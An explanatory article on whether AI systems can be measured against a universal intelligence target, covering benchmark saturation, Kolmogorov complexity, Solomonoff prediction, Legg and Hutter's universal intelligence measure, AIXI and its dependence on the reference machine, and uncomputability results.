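# Measuring the gap between AI systems and a universal intelligence target

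## What is a universal intelligence target, and what would it be used for?

A universal intelligence target is the score that a theoretically optimal, fully general system would get on a test. This system exists only in mathematics, where theorists define it as a learner or predictor that does at least as well as any other system could, on average over every problem a computer could generate. They compare real machines' scores with the target, and the difference is the machine's gap.

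Most tests of artificial intelligence compare a system with people or with rival systems. Testers learn which one did better, but not how much better anything could do. A universal target would give them that number, even after machines had overtaken the people who write the tests.

The idea is decades old, but it has recently appeared in claims about particular products. In June 2026, *SuperARC*, by Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, reported that the leading language models (programs that learn from text to predict what comes next) fall far short of a "Universal Intelligence (UAI) point". Whether this result is a measurement depends on what the point is and whether anyone can work out where it lies.

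### Benchmark scores

A benchmark is a chosen set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Scoring takes two steps, which Hernández-Orallo (2016), in *AI Evaluation*, writes out formally. The tester first finds R(π, μ), the performance of system π on problem μ: 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, say, or the points won in a game. The tester then combines these results into one number, usually a weighted average:

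score = Σ p(μ) × R(π, μ)

Here p(μ) is the weight of problem μ, and the sum runs over all the problems. If the problems have equal weights and each answer is marked right or wrong, the score is the percentage correct.

The weights can change which system scores higher, even when the systems' answers stay the same. Suppose one system gets 90% in arithmetic and 50% in grammar, while another gets 60% and 80%. With equal weights, they tie at 70%. If arithmetic counts double, the first system leads by 77% to 67%.

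### Saturation

Benchmarks become less useful over time. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer reliably separate the top models and those models score near the highest level observed on it. If the top models have similar scores far below any plausible ceiling, the paper calls this stagnation, because a new kind of model may still pull ahead.

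They also measure this bunching with an index. They divide the difference between the best and fifth-best scores by the statistical error expected on a test of that size, then convert the ratio r into exp(−r²). A value near 1 means that the top five are indistinguishable. On a test of 10,000 questions where the best model gets 92% and the fifth gets 90%, the ratio is about 0.5 and the index about 0.78. If the fifth model gets 80% instead, the index falls to 0.002.

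Of the 60 language-model benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues examined, 29 scored 0.7 or higher, but that count depends heavily on how the formula treats test size. The formula uses the square root of the number of questions to stop very large tests from dominating, so it treats 10,000 questions as 100. With the full 10,000, the two-point difference in the example would be decisive and the index practically zero. When the researchers used the full counts on their own data, the benchmarks stayed in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but only 18.3% of them stayed in the same band of the index. The index is therefore fairly reliable for ranking benchmarks by saturation, but much less reliable for counting how many have saturated.

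A benchmark's age and size were the most consistent predictors. Developers tune their systems against the same questions year after year, the questions leak into training data, and a small test can't detect small differences between systems. Keeping the questions secret made no visible difference, but the evidence for this is thin because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private.

Saturation on a sound test, where the top models all score close to the maximum, may mean that they have mastered the task, but the scores alone aren't enough to confirm it. Akhtar and colleagues use the best score observed so far as their ceiling for lack of a better one, so the ceiling rises whenever a better model arrives. A score of 100% isn't always the right ceiling either. They cite SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks in which OpenAI found marking scripts that reject working code, so even a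 perfect programmer would lose points.

### Where a reference point can come from

People are the usual reference for measuring intelligence. Testers scale IQ scores, for example, so that the average person gets 100 and each score shows a position relative to a group. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) thought a relative score unsuitable for machines, because some might outperform others by many orders of magnitude and the population of machines changes with every advance in technology, so they wanted an absolute measure. In *Artificiality's First Exam*, Hernández-Orallo (2026) similarly argues that a benchmark whose difficulty testers calibrate on humans or current AI either becomes circular or soon saturates.

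Testers can also set models against each other. The Elo system, long used in chess, turns wins and losses into ratings and works for any contest between machines. It needs no answer key and has no built-in maximum. But a rating depends on the pool of opponents, so if every player improved by the same amount, no rating would change. Similarly, Hernández-Orallo points out in the 2026 paper that estimating a question's difficulty from how many systems got it right doesn't work for questions that none of them has solved yet.

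The remaining source is mathematics. People have worked out perfect play for some games, such as noughts and crosses. The computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer solved draughts, so a tester can compare a draughts program with perfect play without measuring how well any person or rival program plays.

A smaller game, which Legg and Hutter use for another purpose, shows how to compute a gap. Someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they settle the player guesses how many heads will show: none, one or two. A right guess wins both coins. With fair coins the best strategy is to guess one head every time, which is right in half the rounds and earns 50 cents a round on average. A player who picks among the three guesses at random earns about 33 cents. So:

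gap = target − score = 50 − 33 = 17 cents a round

The most anyone can win in a round is a dollar, but the target is lower because no strategy earns a dollar reliably. A tester who used a dollar as the target would attribute a shortfall of 67 cents a round to the random player, even though 50 of those cents depend on how the coins land.

### Three requirements for a usable target

The coin game has a perfectly good target and tells us almost nothing about intelligence. A target that is to carry claims about intelligence at large has to meet three requirements:

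1. Its value is known. A close estimate would do, provided that somebody can say how close it is.
2. It does not move with arbitrary choices, such as the weights in an average or the programming language in which the tester happens to work.
3. It stands for general intelligence and not for one skill.

Perfect play at draughts has a known value that doesn't depend on the tester's choices, but it is a target only for draughts. Legg and Hutter make the same point with Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. They write that if the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers reworked it.

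Generality is also the requirement that people forget most easily. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) observes that AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were the capability itself, for example by treating a good score on a set of mathematics problems as mathematical reasoning. Replacing the human reference with a mathematical one does not fix this, because even a precisely measured gap between a system and the optimum on a narrow test is still only a measure of performance on that test.

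### Programs, complexity and prediction

The theory tries to define "optimal" for a system that has to cope with everything. It starts with the simpler problem of how to tell a pattern from noise.

One string of 64 binary digits alternates, 0101 and so on to the end. Another records 64 coin tosses and begins 01101100110111100010. Those twenty digits come from *Randomness and Mathematical Proof* (Chaitin, 1975), which printed them next to an alternating string of the same length. The alternating string follows an obvious rule, and the tosses seem to follow none. Yet a fair coin is equally likely to produce either 64-digit string, with a chance of one in 2⁶⁴ (about 18 billion billion), so ordinary probability doesn't capture the difference.

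Program length distinguishes the alternating string from the coin tosses. A program is a finite list of instructions, stored as binary digits, or bits. A universal Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can run any program that any other computer can run. Instructions for the alternating string can be as short as "print 01 32 times", which takes 17 characters. The shortest instructions for the coin tosses are probably "print" followed by all 64 digits, which takes about 70 characters. If both strings were a million digits long, the instructions for the alternating one would be only four characters longer, while those for the coin tosses would grow to about a million characters.

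The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x:

K(x) = min { length of p : U(p) = x }

In this formula, p is a program and U is the reference machine, the universal Turing machine that runs the programs. A different machine gives different values. But a program written for one machine will run on another if an interpreter is placed before it, so the two values can never differ by more than an interpreter's length, however long the string. Legg and Hutter expect that length to be small for reasonable machines. Hernández-Orallo is less comfortable with this, and for a string of 64 digits the interpreter's length could easily exceed the quantity being measured.

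Finding a pattern in a string is informative because most strings, like the coin tosses, have none. There are 2⁶⁴ strings of 64 bits and fewer than 2⁵⁴ programs shorter than 54 bits, so fewer than one string in a thousand can have a program that short.

The algorithmic probability of a string x is the chance that the machine prints x when it runs a program whose bits were chosen by coin tosses. (For the probabilities to add up properly, no valid program may be the beginning of another.) A given program of n bits comes up with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so short programs contribute most, and the total for x is roughly 2 to the power −K(x). If the alternating string has a 20-bit program, a random program prints it about once in a million tries, while random digits produce it about once in 18 billion billion. Someone who sees the alternating string therefore has good reason to think that a rule produced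 it.

In the 1960s the mathematician Ray Solomonoff made a method of prediction out of this:

1. Give every program a starting weight of 2⁻ⁿ, where n is its length in bits.
2. Strike out every program whose output disagrees with the digits seen so far.
3. Let the remaining programs vote on the next digit, each with its weight.

After 64 alternating digits, the short program "keep alternating" predicts 0. A longer program, such as "alternate 64 times, then print 1", fits the evidence equally well but must also specify the exception. If that takes ten more bits, the longer program gets about a thousandth as much weight as the first, and the method predicts 0 with near certainty. For the coin tosses, the programs that list the digits and then add a 0 are about as long as those that add a 1, so the forecast correctly stays close to half and half.

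Ordinary intelligence tests depend on the same preference for simple rules. Legg and Hutter give the series 2, 4, 6, 8, which people continue with 10. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 produces the same four numbers for k = 1 to 4, but gives 58 for k = 5. Although 58 is also consistent with the data, the examiner marks it wrong because the polynomial is needlessly complicated.

K is uncomputable, meaning that no program can compute K(x) for every string x. Finding the shortest program for a string would require trying all the shorter candidates, some of which never stop, and there is no general method for telling which. A program that prints x proves that K(x) is no larger than that program's length, but proving that no shorter program exists is impossible in general. This is why Chaitin wrote that randomness can be precisely defined, but nobody can prove that a given number is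 random. Algorithmic probability and Solomonoff's exact predictions are also uncomputable.

### From prediction to action

Solomonoff's method only predicts from observations, but most of what people call intelligence involves acting. Legg and Hutter therefore borrow four terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn by trial and error. An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a program, an animal or a person. An environment is whatever receives those actions and sends back observations. A reward is a number from 0 to 1 that arrives with each observation and indicates how good the agent's situation is. A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose its next action based on everything that has happened so far. Nothing else about the agent affects its score, so Legg and Hutter use the same symbol, π, for the agent and its policy.

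In the coin game, the guesses are actions, the fallen coins are observations and the winnings are rewards. "Always guess one head" is a policy, and it is the best one when the coins are fair. If the coins are bent so that they nearly always land heads, that policy does badly, and a policy that keeps count of the results and switches to guessing two heads does well. An agent that doesn't know in advance which coins it will face has to predict how they will land in order to choose its actions.

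Legg and Hutter's working definition of intelligence is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Turning this into a score means averaging an agent's rewards over many environments, and the weights p(μ) raise the same problems as in the arithmetic and grammar example. Legg and Hutter take the weights from algorithmic probability, which halves an environment's weight for each extra bit in the shortest program that describes it.

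## How is the most intelligent possible agent defined, and does the answer depend on the computer chosen?

Those weights turn the informal definition into a formula. Legg and Hutter (2005), in *A Universal Measure of Intelligence for Artificial Agents*, drew the definition from what experts had written about human intelligence, and in 2007 they set out the measure in full:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

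Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, stands for the universal intelligence of agent π. The sum runs over every computable environment μ, and V(π, μ) is the total reward π can expect to collect in μ. The formula for benchmark scores has the same form, but it covers a chosen set of questions instead of every computable environment.

### The parts of the formula

An environment is computable if a program can calculate the probability of each observation and reward, given everything that has happened so far. The coin game is computable because a short program can state that each coin lands heads half the time, even though no program can predict the tosses. Legg and Hutter leave out uncomputable environments because nobody could run them on a computer and because most have too little structure for an agent to learn. Infinitely many environments remain, so they can't all have equal weight.

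K(μ), the environment's program length, measures how complex the environment is, not how hard it is to do well in it. Legg and Hutter imagine a complex environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. Its weight is tiny, even though an agent that does nothing would succeed in it. They accept this because they want the measure to favour agents that try simple explanations first, and an explanation is a model of the whole environment, including the parts that don't affect the reward.

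V needs a rule for weighing early rewards against later ones. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 at every step, while another explores for 80 steps, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1 at every step. After 100 steps the first agent leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 steps it trails by 900 to 936. The usual solution is discounting, which shrinks each reward by a fixed factor for every step of delay. With a factor of 0.95, a reward ten steps away counts for about 60% of its value and one a hundred steps away for about 0.6%, so an agent has little reason to plan more than about 20 steps ahead. But someone has to choose the factor, and Legg and Hutter wanted a measure with no such setting. They therefore admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, however long the agent stays in them. V then lies between 0 and 1, and so does Υ, because the weights add up to no more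 than 1.

Legg and Hutter test the formula on some simple agents. An agent that acts at random scores low because it misses even the simplest patterns. Deep Blue does very well at chess, which has a very small weight, and badly almost everywhere else. An agent that only records which actions have brought reward after each observation, and usually repeats the best one, scores higher than either. Agents that remember two steps instead of one, or plan two steps ahead, score higher still.

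### AIXI

No agent can do best in every environment. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" The player keeps the note after a yes and loses it after a no. By the thirteenth note any sensible player is answering yes, but in this game the thirteenth yes gets the player shot. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive, but yes was still the intelligent answer given what the player knew. The most intelligent agent is therefore the one that does best on average across environments, without knowing in advance which one it is in.

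Marcus Hutter had already designed such an agent, called AIXI. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes its rule for choosing an action in one line, which in slightly simplified notation is:

aₖ = argmax Σ … max Σ (rₖ + … + rₘ) × Σ 2^(−length of q)

Here aₖ is the action at step k, each r is a reward, m is the last step of the agent's life, and q is a program that might be the environment. The rule is easiest to follow from right to left:

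1. Weight the programs q that fit the history so far, as in Solomonoff's method of prediction, but with the agent's actions as an extra input.
2. For each possible course of future actions, work out which observations and rewards these programs would produce, and with what total weight.
3. Start at the last step and find the action with the highest average reward there. Move back one step and find the best action on the assumption that the last one will be chosen well, and continue back to the present.
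4. Take the action that comes out best now, see what happens, and begin again.

A chess program searches ahead by alternating between its own best move and its opponent's best reply. AIXI searches in a similar way, but it replaces the opponent's best reply with an average over everything the environment might do.

It follows almost at once that AIXI has the highest possible Υ. Imagine that someone draws an environment at random, using the weights as probabilities, and puts the agent into it without saying which one it is. Υ is the reward the agent can expect from this lottery. Theorists call the lottery the mixture environment, and *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) simply defines AIXI as the optimal policy in it. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) spells out the limits of the claim: other agents may earn more in particular environments, but none can expect more on average under these weights. So the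 universal target and the gap are:

target = Υ(AIXI)

gap = Υ(AIXI) − Υ(π)

Legg and Hutter derived Υ from an earlier ranking of agents, which Hutter had constructed to fit AIXI's equations, so AIXI's perfect score isn't independent evidence that Υ measures intelligence. The argument that it does has to rest on the informal definition of intelligence and on how sensibly Υ ranks simpler agents. AIXI is also uncomputable, so it can serve only as a reference point.

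### A one-step example

Suppose only three environments exist. Each lasts one step, and the agent receives no information before acting. The reward is 1 for the right action and 0 for the wrong one. The first environment has weight 1/2 and rewards action 0. The second and third have weights 1/4 and 1/8, and both reward action 1.

An agent that takes action 0 is right only in the first environment and scores 0.5. An agent that takes action 1 scores 1/4 + 1/8 = 0.375. AIXI takes action 0, so the ceiling is 0.5. An agent that knew which environment it was in could be right every time and score 0.875, but no agent in this test has that knowledge. That makes 0.875 the wrong target, just as a dollar was the wrong target in the coin game.

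These weights correspond to programs of one, two and three bits. On another reference machine, the first environment might need three bits and the third only one:

| | Rewarded action | Weight on machine A | Weight on machine B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First environment | 0 | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| Second environment | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Third environment | 1 | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| **Υ of an agent that takes action 0** | | 0.5 | 0.125 |
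| **Υ of an agent that takes action 1** | | 0.375 | 0.75 |

The ranking reverses even though neither agent has changed what it does. On machine A, the agent that takes action 0 has no gap, while on machine B it falls 0.625 short of a ceiling that has risen to 0.75. A usable target must not change with arbitrary choices, so Υ is usable only if something limits how much it can differ between two reference machines.

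### Why the invariance theorem doesn't help

By the invariance theorem, two machines' values of K for the same string never differ by more than a constant c, the length of an interpreter. A constant of a few hundred bits hardly matters when the string's complexity runs to millions of bits.

In Υ, however, K is an exponent, so adding c bits to a program's length divides an environment's weight by 2^c. The theorem therefore allows a change of machine to multiply or divide a score by up to 2^c. In the three-environment example, c is 2, so the limit is a factor of 4. The score of the agent that takes action 0 fell from 0.5 to 0.125, and the other agent's score doubled. Both changes are within the theorem's limit, yet they reversed the ranking. With a 100-bit interpreter, the factor would be about 10³⁰, which is practically no restriction on scores between 0 and 1.

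The constant becomes negligible for long strings, but not for Υ, which depends mostly on environments with short programs. Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet the few at or below 100 bits almost completely determine the score. The length of an interpreter matters most for these few environments.

In 2007, Legg and Hutter called Υ objective, but in the same list of properties they conceded that the relative intelligence of two agents can change with the reference machine.

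Changing the machine affects prediction much less than it affects action. When Solomonoff's method predicts a sequence that follows a computable rule, the number of its mistakes is at most a constant multiple of the sequence's complexity, so a different machine adds only a fixed number of mistakes. A predictor sees the next digit whether or not it guessed correctly, so the data eventually correct for bad starting weights. But an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, so if its starting weights lead it to avoid some action, it may never collect the evidence that would have corrected them.

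### Starting weights that disable AIXI

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) works out how much damage the choice of computer can do. A prior is the set of starting weights, and it is universal if it gives every computable environment a weight above zero. The paper's version of Υ has the same structure but discounts rewards and includes a somewhat larger class of environments.

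Leike and Hutter begin with the indifference prior, which makes all actions equally good. They assume that the agent's life lasts a known number of steps, m, and that every action is 0 or 1. They then construct a machine that treats the first m bits of each program as a key. At each step where the key has a 1, the machine flips the agent's action before passing it to the rest of the program. Since all keys have the same length, every program that rewards an action has an equally weighted counterpart that rewards the opposite one.

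In the one-step example, the key is a single bit, so each environment splits into two halves that reward different actions. Action 0 scores 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 = 0.4375, and so does action 1. Every agent therefore gets the same score, which is also the maximum possible, so AIXI is optimal whatever it does.

Leike and Hutter call this machine unnatural. It has no programs of m bits or fewer, and it loses its effect if the agent lives longer than m steps.

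Their dogmatic prior does more harm because it doesn't require a fixed lifetime. It is built from any computable policy, such as "do nothing", and a small number ε. The prior adds an environment that behaves exactly like the ordinary mixture while the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever once the agent deviates. Leike and Hutter call this outcome hell. The new environment gets weight 1/2, and the ordinary weights are multiplied by ε/2. Every computable environment still has some weight, so the prior is still universal.

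While AIXI follows the policy, the rigged environment and the ordinary mixture produce the same observations with the same probabilities, so the odds stay at 1 to ε in favour of the rigged environment. Any other action leads to hell unless the ordinary mixture is true, so the expected value of departing from the policy is at most ε/(1 + ε). If ε is 0.01, this limit is just under 0.01, and AIXI will keep to the policy as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so.

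The policy can be very bad. Leike and Hutter consider a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, and a policy that gets only every third bit right. With a prior that is dogmatic about this policy, AIXI also earns a third of the possible reward, whereas a coin-tosser would earn half. In a row of slot machines, AIXI could stay forever at one that pays almost nothing. In both cases, it correctly maximises its expected reward given its starting weights.

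### The top and bottom of the scale

These priors also affect the measure. The agent with the lowest possible score is the one that minimizes reward, which is AIXI with every reward r replaced by 1 − r. Scoring that low takes as much prediction and planning as getting the highest score, because the agent has to work out what would earn reward to avoid it. A random agent scores somewhere in between, and exactly halfway if the weights treat rewards and their opposites symmetrically. No agent can score 0 or 1, because one computable environment gives no reward whatever the agent does, another always gives the maximum, and both have some weight.

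Computable agents can get arbitrarily close to the highest or the lowest possible score. For example, a program could store the reward minimiser's first thousand actions in a table. If later rewards count for very little, the program would score almost as low as the minimiser.

Leike and Hutter take a computable policy that scores near the bottom on one machine, then use the dogmatic prior to build a second machine on which AIXI copies that policy. This AIXI therefore also scores near the bottom when measured on the first machine, although it is the most intelligent agent possible on the second.

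Changing the measure instead of AIXI can produce the same result. We can add an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to hell and any other first action leads to the maximum reward forever. If this environment has 99% of the weight, AIXI scores at most 0.01, while any agent that takes a different first action scores at least 0.99, whatever it does afterwards.

If the measure uses a dogmatic prior, which can be built to favour any computable policy, the favoured policy scores arbitrarily close to the maximum. With a suitable choice of machine, even an agent that does nothing can therefore get a nearly maximal intelligence score.

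### Optimality without weights

Another argument for AIXI as the best agent seemed not to depend on the machine. In 2012 Hutter listed Pareto optimality among AIXI's virtues, which means that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in some. This property involves no averaging, and AIXI has it whichever universal prior it uses.

But Leike and Hutter proved three years later that every other agent has this property too. Suppose agent B did at least as well as agent A in every environment and better in at least one. At some point, the two must respond differently to the same history. An environment can reproduce that history, then give a reward of 1 forever if the next action is the one A would take, and 0 forever otherwise. Leike and Hutter call this a buddy environment. B does worse than A in it, which contradicts the assumption. In the one-step example, too, each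 action does better than the other in some environment, so neither is at least as good as the other in every environment.

The proof also implies that the choice of reference machine can reverse the ranking of any two agents that would respond differently to some history both can reach, while there is still reward to be won. One buddy environment favours the first agent and another favours the second. A universal prior can give nearly all its weight to either environment, so some reference machine will rank the first agent higher and another will rank the second higher.

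Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, concludes that intelligence as Legg and Hutter define it is "entirely subjective". This is right if the definition doesn't specify the machine. Once a machine is fixed, Υ has a definite value for every agent. The results also concern unlucky or deliberately bad choices of machine, so they don't show that Υ would differ greatly between sensible ones. What matters is whether there is a good way to tell which machines are sensible.

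### Looking for a natural machine

The most satisfying answer would be a proof that one machine is simpler or more natural than the rest. Markus Müller looked for such a proof by considering how easily machines can simulate each other. One can imagine moving at random from machine to machine, with a high probability of moving to a machine that the current one can simulate with a short program. If the share of time spent at each machine became stable, the shares would rank the machines by naturalness, but no stable set of shares exists. Leike and Hutter call the attempt remarkable but unsuccessful.

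Another option, suggested by Legg and Hutter, is to limit the number of internal states and symbols that the reference machine may have. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), the computer scientist Bill Hibbard takes up the idea and mentions the machine with the fewest states as a possible choice. Limiting the machine's size would at least exclude machines with an elaborate built-in bias. But the number of states measures simplicity within only one way of describing computers. Someone who describes them with programming languages might count instructions instead and arrive at a different machine.

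A third proposal is to require short interpreters in both directions between the reference machine and some agreed standard. Leike and Hutter object that this only moves the problem to the choice of the standard. Their calculations also suggest that bad machines would pass the test. The dogmatic machine can run the ordinary machine's programs with only log₂(1/ε) extra bits, or about ten bits if ε is a thousandth. In the other direction, the interpreter's length is roughly the number of bits needed to describe the ordinary machine, the policy and ε, which can be small for a policy as simple as "do nothing".

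### Fixing a machine by convention

Perhaps researchers don't need to find the right machine, as long as they all use the same one. Hutter was content to fix "any reasonable U". In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Shane Legg and Joel Veness fixed a machine by building their test around BF, a very small programming language. They call the dependence on the machine perhaps the most worrying potential problem with the measure, and credit Hibbard with highlighting it in 2009. But they argue that a simple and natural machine should give sensible results. In their experiments, the agents they expected to be more intelligent scored higher, and the results stayed qualitatively the same when they made minor changes to BF.

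This is evidence, but not much. Legg and Veness call it a single data point, and find it encouraging mainly because BF was the first and only machine they tried. Small modifications of BF are also a much weaker test than an independently designed machine would be. Legg and Hutter had also expected that switching between simple machines would make little difference to highly intelligent agents. That is plausible for agents that do well in nearly all simple environments, but no theorem supports it, and two agents with similar scores could easily swap ranks, as a shift of two bits was enough to show in the one-step example.

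Agreeing on one reference machine would make results comparable, but choosing a different machine can change the order of the agents as well as their scores. Measuring longitude from Greenwich doesn't have this problem, because moving the zero line shifts every longitude by the same amount. A gap measured on BF therefore depends on both the agent and BF, and anyone who reports it as a property of the agent alone needs evidence from other machines.

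### Restricting the environments

The dogmatic prior works because some mistakes are irreversible. If the measure included only environments in which an agent can always recover, there would be no hell to steer it away from any action. Leike and Hutter name one class of environments where this restriction helps. In this class, the next observation depends only on the current situation and action, and the agent can always return to any situation. If the agent also looks further and further ahead as time goes on, its performance approaches the best possible, whatever weights it started with.

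Restricting the tasks to prediction also helps, because a predictor's guesses don't change the sequence. Even a dogmatic AIXI predicts well if it considers only the next reward, since possible later punishment can't affect its choice.

With either restriction, the target no longer measures the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The first rules out irreversible mistakes, which people and machines can make in the real world, and the second leaves out action because it covers only prediction. The first guarantee also concerns the long run, while Υ averages rewards over the agent's whole lifetime, including the early period when it is still learning, and different weights will generally give different averages.

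The other possibility is to keep the environments and change the agent. AIXI explores too little, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) restates the problem of bad priors and notes that extra exploration can ease it. One method is Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws one of the environments it still considers possible, acts for a while as if that were the true one, and then draws again. Leike proved that such an agent's expected reward approaches that of the best policy in the long run.

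But this kind of guarantee is weaker than it sounds. Leike and Hutter point out that an agent can satisfy one version of it by entering a trap, where it earns almost nothing but can no longer do better. Exploring enough to meet the guarantee can also require actions that the agent itself calculates to be very dangerous. And because the guarantee describes only what happens eventually, it doesn't give a number to subtract a system's score from.

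### Environments as voters

Alexander replaces the weighted average with a vote between two agents, in which each environment counts as one vote for the agent that earns more reward in it, or for a tie. Only the direction of the difference matters, as with wins in the Elo system, so doing extremely well in a few simple environments no longer brings a large advantage.

The votes must still be combined into a ranking. Arrow's impossibility theorem, a result about elections, applies when there are finitely many voters and at least three options. If the rule must respect unanimous votes and rank any two options using only the voters' preferences between those two, the only possible rule is a dictatorship, in which one voter decides everything. Here, that would mean ranking agents by a single environment, which would be useless because another agent can earn the same reward in that environment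 by blindly repeating the same actions.

However, there are infinitely many environments, and with infinitely many voters other rules exist. Each rule corresponds to an ultrafilter, which specifies which sets of voters form a winning bloc. For any set of voters, either that set or the set of all remaining voters wins, but not both. Any set that contains a winning bloc also wins, and so does the overlap of two winning blocs. Agent A is more intelligent than agent B if the environments in which A earns more reward than B form a winning bloc. Alexander proves that this always gives a consistent ranking, in which if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C.

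This method still requires an arbitrary choice, now of environments and ultrafilter. Alexander acknowledges that A can beat B with one combination and lose to it with another, and suggests that different combinations might measure different kinds of intelligence. The method is also hard to apply in practice, because logicians have proved that non-dictatorial ultrafilters exist but that nobody can write one down. Even with one, a tester would learn only which of two agents was more intelligent, not how far either falls short of the best possible agent, because the votes don't reflect the size of any difference.

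## Can a target be used if no computer can calculate or reach it?

Suppose researchers did agree on a reference machine. K(x) and AIXI's score on Υ would then have definite values, but both would still be uncomputable. For someone who wants to use them as targets, that word covers three separate problems:

1. **Calculation.** No program can work out the target's value.
2. **Attainment.** No real system can reach the target.
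3. **Certification.** If a system did reach the target, nobody could prove it.

### An unattainable target with a known value

Engineers have long used a target that no machine can reach. A heat engine, such as a steam turbine, takes heat from something hot, turns part of it into work and releases the rest into something cold. The Carnot efficiency, named after the French engineer Sadi Carnot, is the largest share of the heat that any such engine could turn into work:

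Carnot efficiency = 1 − (cold temperature / hot temperature)

Both temperatures are in kelvin, which count from absolute zero. With steam at 600 kelvin and cooling water at 300, the limit is 50%. An engine would have to run infinitely slowly to reach it, so every real engine falls short. If a turbine is 35% efficient, its gap is 15 percentage points, and its designers know they can't gain more than that without changing the temperatures.

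A target can be useful even if it is unattainable. Leike and Hutter show how much AIXI depends on the reference machine, but still allow that it may serve as a "gold standard for AI". However, an engineer can calculate the Carnot limit on a heat engine's efficiency from two temperature readings, while no instrument or program can determine Kolmogorov complexity (K) or AIXI's score.

### Why no program can calculate K

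The usual proof adapts a puzzle that Bertrand Russell credited to an Oxford librarian, G. G. Berry. The phrase "the smallest positive integer not definable in under sixty letters" has 57 letters, so it seems to define a number that has no definition that short. In English, we can blame this contradiction on the vague word "definable". Program length is precise, so the same contradiction about programs must come from a false assumption.

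Assume that some program calculates K(x) for every string x, and that it is a million bits long. Someone could then build it into a larger program that works as follows:

1. Go through all strings in order, starting with the shortest.
2. Calculate K for each one.
3. Print the first string whose K is at least two million, then stop.

Such a string must exist, because there are infinitely many strings and only finitely many programs shorter than two million bits. The extra instructions might take a thousand bits, making the larger program about 1,001,000 bits long. Yet it prints a string that no program shorter than two million bits can print, so the assumption was false. The same argument works for a longer K program if we raise the threshold in step 3 to match.

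### Approaching K from above

A computer can still get closer and closer to K(x). It runs all possible programs side by side, giving each a few steps at a time so that one that never stops can't hold up the others. As it goes, it keeps the length of the shortest program found so far that prints x and stops. That length can only fall, and it eventually reaches K(x) because the shortest program for x will get enough steps to finish.

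But nothing shows when this happens. The record could stand for a billion years and then be broken, because a shorter program that is still running might print x. K is limit computable, which means that a program can produce a series of estimates that eventually settles on the right value, whether or not anything shows that it has settled.

Chaitin showed that a mathematician could prove the record is final only up to a point. Given a consistent system of axioms and a number n, a program can search through all proofs from these axioms until it finds one that a specific string has a K of at least n, and then print that string. The program needs a fixed number of bits for the axioms and the proof checker, say 5,000, plus a few dozen to specify n. If n were a million and the search succeeded, a program of little more than 5,000 bits would print a string that had been proved to require at least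 a million, so no such proof can exist.

Every system of axioms thus has a ceiling, a little above 5,000 bits in this example, above which it can't prove a lower bound on K for any string. All but finitely many strings are more complex than that, so the axioms can establish the exact value of K for only finitely many strings. Stronger axioms can raise the ceiling but can't remove it.

### What a tester can still say about a gap

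Suppose a test asks for the shortest program that prints a string x. A model returns a program of 120 bits, and the tester runs it to check that it works. The shortest program anyone has found for x is 90 bits long. K(x) is unknown, but it can't be more than 90, so:

gap = 120 − K(x) ≥ 120 − 90 = 30 bits

The tester has proved that the model's gap is at least 30 bits. If someone later finds a 70-bit program, the bound rises to 50 bits, and no later discovery can lower it.

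Suppose a second model had returned the 90-bit program. It would have matched the best known answer at the time, but it could still have had a gap. After the 70-bit discovery, testers would know that the gap was at least 20 bits. A tester can therefore show that a gap exists, but in general can't show that a system has closed it.

Comparing the two models doesn't require knowing K(x), because the second model's program is 30 bits shorter than the first's whatever K(x) is. But a claim about how much of the first model's gap the second has closed, such as half, does require it. If K(x) is 90, the second model has closed the whole gap. If K(x) is 30, the first model's gap is 90 bits and the second's is 60, so the second model has closed only a third of it.

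Strings that a tester makes by tossing coins are a partial exception. Very few strings have a program much shorter than themselves, so if a model lists the digits, its answer is very probably close to the best possible. This argument is statistical. It relies on how the tester made the string and doesn't prove that a particular string has no much shorter program. It also works best for strings with no pattern to find, which make poor test questions.

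Gaps on Υ are harder to bound. A tester can count the bits in a model's program but can't calculate the model's Υ exactly, because the weights in the formula contain K. So both the target and the score are estimates, and an error in either could make the gap look larger or smaller than it is.

### How uncomputable AIXI is

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, prove that no program can run AIXI, whichever reference machine defines it. If a program could, another program could use a copy of AIXI to run an environment. This environment would give a reward of 0 as long as the agent does what the copy would do, and 1 forever once the agent does something else.

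AIXI gives every computable environment some weight, so suppose this environment starts with a weight of one in a million. While AIXI keeps earning nothing, it learns to predict the results of its own behaviour, and its expected reward from carrying on falls below a millionth. Doing something else is worth at least a millionth, because there is at least that much chance that it leads to the maximum reward forever. AIXI always takes the action with the highest expected reward, so it should do something else. But the copy is AIXI, so AIXI can't act differently from it, and this contradiction means the program can't exist.

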